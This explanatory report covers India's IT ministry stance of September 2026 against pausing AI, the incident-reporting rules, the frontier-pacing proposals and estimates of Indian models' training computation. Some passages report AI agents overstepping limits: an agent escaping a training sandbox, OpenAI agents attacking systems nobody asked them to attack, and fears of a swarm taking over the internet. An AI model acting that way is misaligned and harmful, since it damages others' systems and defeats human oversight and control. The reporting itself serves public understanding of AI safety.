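# India's IT ministry on calls to slow AI: the September 2026 statement, its reasoning and the rules on reporting AI incidents

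## What the ministry's sources said in September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Press Trust of India (PTI), the country's largest news agency, reported that India saw no reason to slow its work on AI, citing unnamed "IT Ministry sources". Calls for a pause were in the news after researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading AI companies had publicly warned that increasingly powerful models might bring catastrophe. The sources said that those calls concern the most advanced models, and that India mostly builds other things. They also said that Indian organisations must already report when an AI system acts beyond its task, and that the government was tightening this requirement.

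### The ministry, the agency and the technology

The "IT Ministry" is India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, below "the ministry"). Ashwini Vaishnaw heads the ministry, which oversees most of the country's rules for computers and the internet. In February 2026, for example, the government changed those rules to require labels on AI-generated content, according to the Telugu-language news article *ఏఐ దూకుడుకు బ్రేకులు?* (Satya, 2026).

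In their quoted answers, the sources mention an obligation to report but do not name the agency that receives the reports. Reports of cyber incidents go to the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), an agency under the ministry. For example, a hospital must tell CERT-In if criminals lock its patient records for ransom.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, so a model stops being one as better models appear. An example from the summer of 2026 is Anthropic's Mythos 5, which *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) called the company's most advanced model.

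A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. If a laboratory trained a modest model on text in Hindi, Tamil and other Indian languages, one company might adapt it to answer farmers' questions and another to summarise court papers. Nearly all frontier models are foundation models, but a foundation model can be far less capable than those at the frontier. So a country can train its own models and still truthfully say that it is not at the frontier.

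An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with software tools, over many steps with little human direction. An agent assigned to fix a fault in a company's website might read the code, change it, run tests and publish the repair. If it also logs into a customer database that nobody mentioned, it has gone beyond its task.

### The answers, one by one

Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) carries PTI's report, including the quotations. The main question to the sources was whether India was considering slowing the pace of AI, given the alarm abroad. "We are not at the frontier end of it," they said, and so there was "no reason we should pause any of our research". A pause stops some specified kind of work for a while, whereas a slowdown only reduces its pace, so someone could reject a pause and still accept a slowdown.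 PTI reports in its opening sentence that India sees no reason to "slow down", but the quoted words reject only a halt to Indian research.

The next sentence in the quotation is "The issue is coming up with frontier models." This could mean that the problem arises with frontier models, or that the problem is people devising them. On either reading, the sources place the danger outside Indian laboratories. Analysts who spoke to the Singapore broadcaster CNA ten days later agreed that India is not yet pushing the frontier. They said it has more immediate worries about the spread of AI through its economy (CNA, *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026).

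PTI paraphrased the sources' account of India's intention. In PTI's wording, India's aim "right from the beginning" was not necessarily to build frontier models, but to build applications and models that work for its people. "Not necessarily" doesn't rule out building frontier models, and the record suggests why someone might want to keep that option open.

The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), a ministry press release of 19 December 2025, emphasises using AI to solve real-world problems. The minister, Vaishnaw, said much the same on the record on 6 November 2026, when he repeated the aim of making India the world's capital of AI applications, according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026).

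Other official texts sound more ambitious. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission, its main AI programme, in March 2024. A reply to Parliament of 7 February 2025, in the records of the upper house, Rajya Sabha (2025), describes the mission's vision as making India a "global leader in artificial intelligence" and lists the mission among steps to develop "sovereign AI capabilities". Neither goal requires a frontier model, but both suggest a country unwilling to leave frontier work to others. The July 2026 report is harder to reconcile with the sources' account. Gupta wrote that the ministry was speeding up work on indigenous frontier models after the United States restricted access to Mythos 5. If that report is right, "right from the beginning" may fairly describe 2024 and 2025 but not the ministry's plans in the summer before the briefing.

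On safety, the sources said that "of course" they were concerned, but that this concern did not oblige India to pause. PTI's report gives the end of that answer as "I don't there is a need to pause", which is missing a verb, presumably "think". Dots just before these words suggest that PTI cut something. The missing verb suggests that PTI was taking down speech rather than copying a prepared text, and the "I" suggests that at least this answer came from one person, although PTI writes "sources" throughout. The sources named no particular danger and no safety measure beyond the reporting of incidents.

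Reporting came up in a separate question. A journalist asked whether the government would tighten the system for notifying incidents, in view of recent cases of AI agents acting on their own beyond their intended tasks. The question, as PTI gives it, identifies none of those cases. The reply had several parts, and they differ in how much they claim:

- "Cybersecurity threat and cyber incidents include an incident of this nature." This is an interpretation of existing law. The sources were treating a straying AI agent as a kind of event that the cyber rules already cover, with no need for a new category.
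- "As it is, an obligation to report exists." This follows if the interpretation is correct. It does not follow for every AI incident, since an AI system can do harm (by giving a patient bad medical advice, say) without any breach of computer security.
- The government "will have to tighten the norms, timeframe and content of the reporting". On a natural reading, the norms are the rules on who must report what, the timeframe is how quickly, and the content is what a report has to include.
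- "We are already doing that." The sources moved in one breath from something the government would have to do to something already under way.

The last of these is the boldest statement in the briefing, and the sources gave no evidence for it, such as a draft, a committee or a consultation.

Some of the coverage was less cautious than these answers. Business Standard's headline attributes the position to the "IT ministry", with no mention of unnamed sources. Rediff ran the same PTI copy as *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026) and added its own summary, which said that India "will not slow down" its AI development and that the ministry is committed to "accelerating" it. The sources said neither in the words PTI quoted. "Will not" is a promise, whereas the sources said they saw no reason to pause, a judgement that could change with circumstances.

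### What Vaishnaw had said four days earlier

PTI's report also quotes Vaishnaw by name, from remarks he made on Thursday 17 September. His remarks deal with a different question from the sources' statements. In the passages PTI quotes, the minister discussed why AI needs regulation and did not mention a pause, the frontier or incident reporting.

Vaishnaw said that every new technology brings benefits and risks, so regulation, which is "primarily about user safety", always has a role. With AI, the user-safety side is very large. The minister compared AI with nuclear technology, which is "very physical", so that "the imagination of how to be safe is much easier". In PTI's account, Vaishnaw did not explain the comparison, but the idea is probably that most people can picture what keeps a reactor safe, such as thick walls, a way to shut it down and distance from a city. The equivalent is much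 less clear for software that millions of people use for unrelated purposes, and which can hurt one of them through a forged video and another through a stolen password.

(Whether nuclear safety is really so easy to imagine is another matter. Reactor accidents have come from operators' mistakes and badly designed procedures as well as from physical faults. But Vaishnaw's claim was only comparative.)

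The minister drew no conclusion about which rules India should adopt, but said the government was working with industry to find the right way to regulate. Satya wrote the next morning that India had no single AI statute, and that the Information Technology Act, the data protection act and other rules each covered some aspects of AI. Satya added that the government was discussing with technology companies whether it needed more rules.

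"User safety" is also a narrower concern than the one behind the calls to slow AI. It concerns people who use AI products or encounter their output, and Satya's examples are deepfake videos and cloned voices. The researchers warned of harm to humanity at large from models that may not yet exist. Nothing Vaishnaw said on the Thursday answers those warnings, and it would be a mistake to read his remarks as endorsing what the sources said on the Monday.

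The occasion of Vaishnaw's remarks is uncertain. PTI does not name one, and Satya says they came in a recent interview but not who conducted it. IANS's *Foundation of semiconductor industry laid in India* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw spoke to the agency that day on the sidelines of SEMICON India 2026, a chip-industry event in New Delhi. He may have made the AI remarks in the same round of conversations, but the IANS report deals with chips, and no published account connects the two.

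There is even less information about the sources' own remarks on 21 September. PTI mentions questions and answers, but no event, press conference or document. The New Indian Express' *Ashwini Vaishnaw cautions industry about cyberattacks* (2026), published the day before the briefing, is an on-the-record PTI interview with the minister about threats to the chip industry. On a pause, however, PTI had only unnamed sources. The ministry may have deliberately kept its answer informal, or these may simply have been the people PTI could reach.

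### What a briefing by unnamed sources is worth

Indian ministries regularly disclose policy in this way. In June 2026 TelecomLive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion* reported, again citing "sources", that the government was reassessing the mission's priorities after US authorities suspended foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Such briefings can be a good guide to what people inside a ministry are thinking. They also let officials test how companies and other governments react to a position, and drop it later without retracting anything.

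A ministry source's remark to a reporter has no legal force. India's Supreme Court held in *Bachhittar Singh v. State of Punjab* (1962) that even a minister's written note on an official file is not a government order until the government has expressed it in the proper constitutional form and communicated it to the person it affects. A remark to a reporter is much less formal than such a note. If the ministry wants to make companies report incidents faster or in more detail, the requirement must be in a binding text. CERT-In could issue a new direction, as it did in April 2022, the government could publish new rules in the official gazette, or Parliament could pass an Act.

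An unattributed answer to a journalist is a less reliable guide to policy than a written text from the ministry, and even a written text may not last. On 1 March 2024 the government issued an advisory telling online platforms to seek its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indian users, then withdrew it within weeks. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the withdrawal as evidence of how quickly the government changes course on AI.

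S. Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant, said at an industry event in July 2026 that the time had come to look at separate AI regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation*. Vaishnaw had gone further in June, as exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook* reports, saying that India needs a new law because AI has changed so much since the Information Technology Act of 2000. Reporters can ask either of them what came of those remarks, but they can't follow up in the same way with unnamed "IT Ministry sources".

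The briefing puts some slight political pressure on the ministry. The sources said "We are already doing that" in September 2026, so people can fairly ask later what the ministry was doing then and when it finished. The sources also gave companies useful notice by saying that cyber incidents include mishaps caused by AI agents. A company whose agent got into somebody else's server would struggle to argue credibly that it thought the rules covered only human hackers. But a court would decide whether the rules cover AI agents from their text, and the sources cited no clause.

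They also gave no date for the tighter norms and did not say which legal instrument would contain them. That second gap was a real one in September, because the ministry's leaders had been talking about a new law all summer, and stricter reporting could have gone into that law or into a quick amendment of CERT-In's existing directions. (Vaishnaw later promised a consultation paper on AI regulation, which was running late on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).)

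The sources took no position on whether countries that build frontier models should pause. PTI's report presents their answer alongside that of the Trump administration, which opposed a halt, arguing that slowing down could weaken American leadership and give China an advantage. The Indian sources did not cite a race with other countries. Their reason for carrying on was that the calls concerned models built by others, and someone could accept that reason and still think that OpenAI and Anthropic should stop immediately.

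## What the calls to slow AI asked for

Few of the people behind the alarm of September 2026 were asking for a pause in the strict sense. Under the words "pause" and "slowdown" people were making four different requests:

- A halt to training. For a fixed time, or until some condition holds, developers stop making models more capable than a stated level. Everyone can go on using the models that exist.
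- A slower pace agreed among companies. Training continues, but the companies take longer over each advance. They need an agreement because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster rival.
- A conditional limit. Developers train up to a stated level of capability and go beyond it only when they can show adequate safeguards.
- A limit on deployment. Developers train what they like, but they can't release a model until it passes a test or a regulator approves it.

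Which one a government adopts makes a practical difference. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September an AI agent got out of a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI responded by pausing work on its strongest models, both training and testing. A rule about releases would not have prevented that escape, because it happened during training.

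### The warnings, from July to September

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. The signatories feared that this would speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results, and they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. News coverage soon lost this distinction, as when ABC7 Los Angeles ran a CNN report under the title *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

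The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, was harsher. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability that goes on to improve itself. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake.

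His request was much vaguer than his accusation. He urged researchers at the laboratories to ask themselves whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind" or to "call for different conditions". Fortune (2026) complained that he did not answer the most important question, what should be done.

Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another research lead, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports both statements. The statements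 are good evidence of what people inside the company fear, but neither contains a request.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that, during the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

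He was also explicit that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps, and each has a different addressee:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that someone can check what it promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
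- The United States and other democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei had seen little value in earlier calls for a pause. In the best known, an open letter of March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from the delay, whereas researchers can now see in detail how things go wrong in current models. In his view, an extra year or two, used well, could now greatly reduce the danger.

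Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself at all. That is a fair objection to companies setting the pace among themselves, but a weaker one to Amodei's first step, which gives outsiders access.

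Senator Bernie Sanders also proposed an actual halt. After Coxon's posts he said that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, two days after the briefing in New Delhi. It would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had issued safety rules, after which such systems would need federal approval before deployment. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Sanders summed up the bill with the words "slow it down", although it would halt work on the most advanced systems.

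Amodei had already proposed limiting deployment in June, before the September alarm. He called for compulsory third-party testing of frontier models above a certain threshold of computing power, and for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to the summary of his essay in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

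### The antitrust suit and the White House

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, their main evidence is Amodei's essay and the approving replies of 12 September.

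Public statements may not be enough to support the lawsuit, because American antitrust law on such arrangements requires an agreement, and executives who praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything. But the suit exposed a real obstacle, one that Amodei had foreseen when he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption before they began. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint is about a private deal, so it would not apply to a pace set by law.

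The Trump administration did not want to set one. It objected that a halt would help China, an argument familiar from arms races. If American laboratories stop and Chinese ones carry on, the dangerous models will still be built, and a rival will own them. Trump had also resisted calls for closer oversight in general, which put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk.

Amodei accepts much of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to keep American export restrictions while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. Unlike the administration, he believes that companies can slow down together without giving up the American lead. Whether they can depends on how large that lead is and how well anyone could verify Chinese promises,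 and Amodei concedes that verification is hard.

(The administration did not refuse all cooperation with Beijing. Amodei's November essay welcomes its steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.)

### Attempts to make the limit measurable

A slowdown is hard to enforce unless someone can measure how fast a company is developing AI. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. Amodei's November essay outlined a US law with five elements, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which each AI system builds a better successor.

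OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If the tokens that really come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

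loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as predicting a coin toss, and lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the figures are natural logarithms. He does not know what those abilities will be. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

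Davidmanheim (2026) raised a technical objection the same day in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Companies split text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in four. If the first model treats the word as one token, its loss on that token is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the second splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of one in two, its loss per token is ln 2, or about 0.69. The second model then seems far closer to the limit, even though both predicted the word equally well. Developers could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character, so the objection is a reason to define the measure carefully rather than drop the idea.

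On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a general policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. As Constantin noted, they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

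Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing would have to make up for them. He explains that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became much better at writing code or doing research. That seems a serious defect in a limit meant to restrain self-improving AI, but it does not undermine the principle of a conditional limit, on which the two companies were close by early December.

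### Did anyone ask countries behind the frontier to slow down?

The ministry's reply depends on the claim that the calls concerned frontier models. The operative words of each request are fairly clear about this.

| Who asked, and when (2026) | Whom they asked | What they wanted, and on what condition | Words that set the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | US government | Limit on deployment until a model passes outside tests | Frontier models "above a compute threshold" (a summary's wording) |
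| Laboratory employees, July | US government | Tools for slowing down later | "the frontier of automated AI development" |
| Coxon, September | Researchers at AI laboratories | "different conditions", not specified | "a superintelligent RL run" (RL is reinforcement learning) |
| Amodei, 12 September | Frontier companies, then governments | Slower agreed pace, with time for safeguards that outsiders confirm | "Frontier AI companies within democratic countries" |
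| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | US Congress | Halt until federal rules exist, then approval before deployment | "the most advanced AI systems" (Associated Press's wording) |
| Pachocki, 22 November | Frontier developers | Conditional limit, until monitoring reaches a milestone | "frontier model developers" |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Frontier laboratories | Conditional limit, until a company shows safeguards | "every frontier lab" |

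None of the seven calls asked a country or a developer below the frontier to stop or slow its own work. PTI wrote that the calls were "largely" about frontier models, but these seven were entirely about them. OpenAI had made the same distinction in a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, which warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

However, some of the calls asked something of governments that have no frontier laboratories. Amodei's third step is addressed to "the US and other democratic governments", which includes India's. The July signatories wanted an international effort, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. A week after the briefing, Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) discussed a pause "aimed at frontier-model development in the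 US". That description fits the Sanders bill well enough, but it doesn't cover requests that other governments help to set standards or negotiate with China, either of which they could do without pausing any research at home.

The exemption for developers below the frontier may also be temporary. The 2023 letter set its threshold at GPT-4, then the frontier, which many less advanced developers have since overtaken. A limit fixed at a certain perplexity would likewise apply first to the leaders and later to anyone else who reached it. Neither Pachocki's wording nor Altman and Brockman's exempts a laboratory because of its country, so an Indian company that reached the threshold before the safeguards existed would also have to stop.

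## How far India is from the frontier

No Indian company is close to such a threshold. Training the largest Indian language model released by early December 2026 took less than a hundredth of the computation above which Californian law classes a model as "frontier". The model scores about as well as cheaper American models from the spring of 2025. The sources were therefore right to say "we are not at the frontier end of it". Their other claim, that India had not necessarily set out to build frontier models, is less well supported.

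### Capability and computation

One way to find out whether a model is at the frontier is to give it and other models the same benchmark, a fixed set of problems with checkable answers, and compare the scores. This measures what models can do, but once most good models score above 90 per cent, the benchmark no longer separates the best from the merely competent. Testing also requires a finished model, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to know in advance which projects to watch.

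Some laws therefore classify models by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this before they start. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

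Both numbers soon become outdated as measures of the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so the European threshold roughly marks where the frontier stood in 2023. Computation can also understate how capable a model is. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the American leaders with a model that took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

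### The IndiaAI Mission's money and processors

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion at the time), according to PMIndia, the prime minister's website. The plan included at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models), investment in Indian foundation models and funding for start-ups.

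The government has spent the money slowly. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) says it spent 19 crore rupees in the first year. It budgeted 2,000 crore for the second year, later cut that estimate to 800 crore, and budgeted 1,000 crore for 2026–27. With the revised estimate, the three years total about 1,800 crore, less than a fifth of the five-year total. Private investors don't make up the shortfall. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at about fifty times India's.

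Processors arrived faster. In the first round of bidding, ten companies undertook to supply 18,693 of them, including 12,896 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). By February 2026 the Press Information Bureau counted more than 38,000, available at a subsidised rate of 65 rupees an hour. The bureau calls all of them high-end, which overstates the quality of some: an official quoted an unsubsidised rate of 57 rupees an hour for one of the scheme's Intel chips, compared with about 140 for an H100. In October the government proposed adding 10,000 more processors and guaranteeing suppliers up to five years of use, according to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026).

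The suppliers need that guarantee because Indian demand is weak. A senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government is likely to encourage suppliers to rent them to customers abroad. By August it had approved 9.3 million processor-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 38,000 processors busy for about ten days. (The total probably leaves out the large blocks reserved for foundation models. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has 13,640 processors behind its plans, according to Analytics India Magazine, and could use up 9.3 million hours in a month.)

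In theory, this hardware could train a far bigger model than India has yet produced. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. If all 12,896 H100s from the first round were used to train one model, the training run would pass the European threshold in about three weeks and the Californian one in seven or eight months. But the chips belong to several companies, and a single training run needs processors that are close together and connected by very fast links. Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of about 200,000 processors.

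Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, told Business Standard that India should give its subsidised processors to a few developers, because "scale compounds disproportionately in the world of frontier models". That is probably right if the aim is a frontier model, but much less clearly so if the aim is 237 useful projects.

### What Indian developers have released

The mission has chosen 20 proposals for support, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones, and lets the developers keep the intellectual property. The largest released model is Sarvam-105B, from the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes training the model from scratch, entirely in India, on the mission's processors. LLM Stats' *Sarvam-105B* dates the release to 6 March 2026.

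| Model | Developer | Use | Parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B | Sarvam AI | Reasoning, code, work with software tools | 105 billion | March 2026 |
| Sarvam-30B | Sarvam AI | Real-time conversation | 30 billion | March 2026 |
| Varya | Avataar AI | Video | 14 billion | June 2026 |
| Chariot-1 | Chariot | Text, with a separate speech model | 10.7 billion | November 2026 |
| Dhir 5B | ZenteiQ | Language | 5 billion, going by the name | By November 2026 |
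| Param-1 | BharatGen | Text | 2.9 billion | 2025 |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts to find good values. The figure for Varya comes from *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (The Pioneer, 2026), the figure for Chariot-1 from *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026), and the figure for Param-1 from the Department of Science and Technology.

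Soket, one of the first four start-ups the mission chose, has released a foundation model called EKA-1. Tech Mahindra, Fractal, Gnani, Gan AI and Shodh AI were still working on language models in November and expected to release them over the next 12 to 15 months, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). (Gnani had already launched a speech model.)

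### An estimate of the computation

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. So

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Sarvam-105B needs one correction. It is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each layer contains many small sub-networks (128 in this case) and sends each token to only a few of them. Most of the 105 billion parameters therefore sit idle for any given token, and only the active ones belong in the formula. Build Fast with AI, a company that teaches AI skills, puts the active parameters at about 10.3 billion. Sarvam AI gives the training data as 12 trillion tokens. Hence

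6 × (10.3 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations.

| Model or threshold | Training operations | Multiple of Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|
| Param-1 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.2 |
| Sarvam-30B (2.4 billion active) | 2.3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| Sarvam-105B | 7.4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| European Union threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 27 |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 135 |
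| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 670 |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the other model figures come from the formula.

The number of active parameters is the least certain input, but even if all 105 billion parameters were active for every token, the total would be 7.6 × 10²⁴, still below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The formula also leaves out some of the computation for long texts and the reinforcement learning that Sarvam AI did after the main training. Including them would have to multiply the original estimate by 13 to reach the threshold, which seems very unlikely for a company of this size.

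Sarvam-105B may not be the Indian model that took the most computation to train. In July 2026 Sarvam AI announced a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). If that model uses all of its parameters for every token, its estimated training computation is 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The difference between the estimates for the two models is well within the method's margin of error.

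The frontier figure is much less certain. The leading American laboratories no longer publish these numbers, so outsiders estimate them from cluster size and the length of the training run, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Grok 4 is also well over a year old, and the best models of late 2026 probably took more compute to train, so the factor of 670 probably understates the gap.

A single training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 350 million hours on H100 chips at 40 per cent efficiency. At 140 rupees an hour, it would cost roughly 4,900 crore rupees, nearly half the mission's five-year budget.

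### What the scores add

Sarvam-105B is more capable than its training computation alone suggests. It scores 90.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, whereas OpenAI reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023. Sarvam AI achieved this with about a twenty-seventh of the computation used for GPT-4, because data and methods have improved across the industry since then. On MMLU, an Indian company has overtaken the model that the 2023 open letter used as its threshold.

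The frontier has also moved. Sarvam AI compared its model with larger ones from the spring of 2025, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Sarvam-105B beat both at finding obscure facts on the web. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in published software, it solved 45 per cent, against 68.1 for o4-mini and 66.6 for Claude Sonnet 4. The company says that other laboratories train their newest models on much larger clusters. When it advertised its prices in July, it compared them with those of GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, its rivals' cheaper models.

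Indian officials have been less modest. One told Business Standard in November that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official named no test, and the percentage depends almost entirely on which one you pick. Take the scores that Google and Anthropic announced for new models in November 2025, several months before Sarvam-105B came out:

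- On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Sarvam-105B scores 78.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 91.9. The ratio is 86 per cent.
- On SWE-bench Verified, Sarvam-105B's 45 is 56 per cent of the 80.9 that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists wrote to be harder than earlier tests, Sarvam-105B scores 11.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 37.5. The ratio is 30 per cent.

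The Indian model does best on the test where the leading models were already scoring near the maximum, and worst on the test with the most room for improvement. This is typical of a model some way behind the frontier, and it makes "80 per cent" almost meaningless as a measure of how far behind the model is. The two American models are also a year old.

Indian languages are the exception. Sarvam AI tested Sarvam-105B in all 22 languages listed in India's constitution, using Gemini 3 as the judge, and reports that the model won about 90 per cent of its comparisons with other models. Chariot's researchers devised a shared alphabet of 350 letters for 12 Indian scripts, so that a model can learn from the similarities between languages. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), this cuts the number of tokens in Indian text by a factor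 of up to 2.5 compared with OpenAI's method, and improves results in Indian languages by 5 to 8 per cent for the same computation. This research is original and useful to people who write in Odia or Punjabi, but it doesn't bring India closer to the general capabilities that define a frontier model.

### Did India ever mean to build frontier models?

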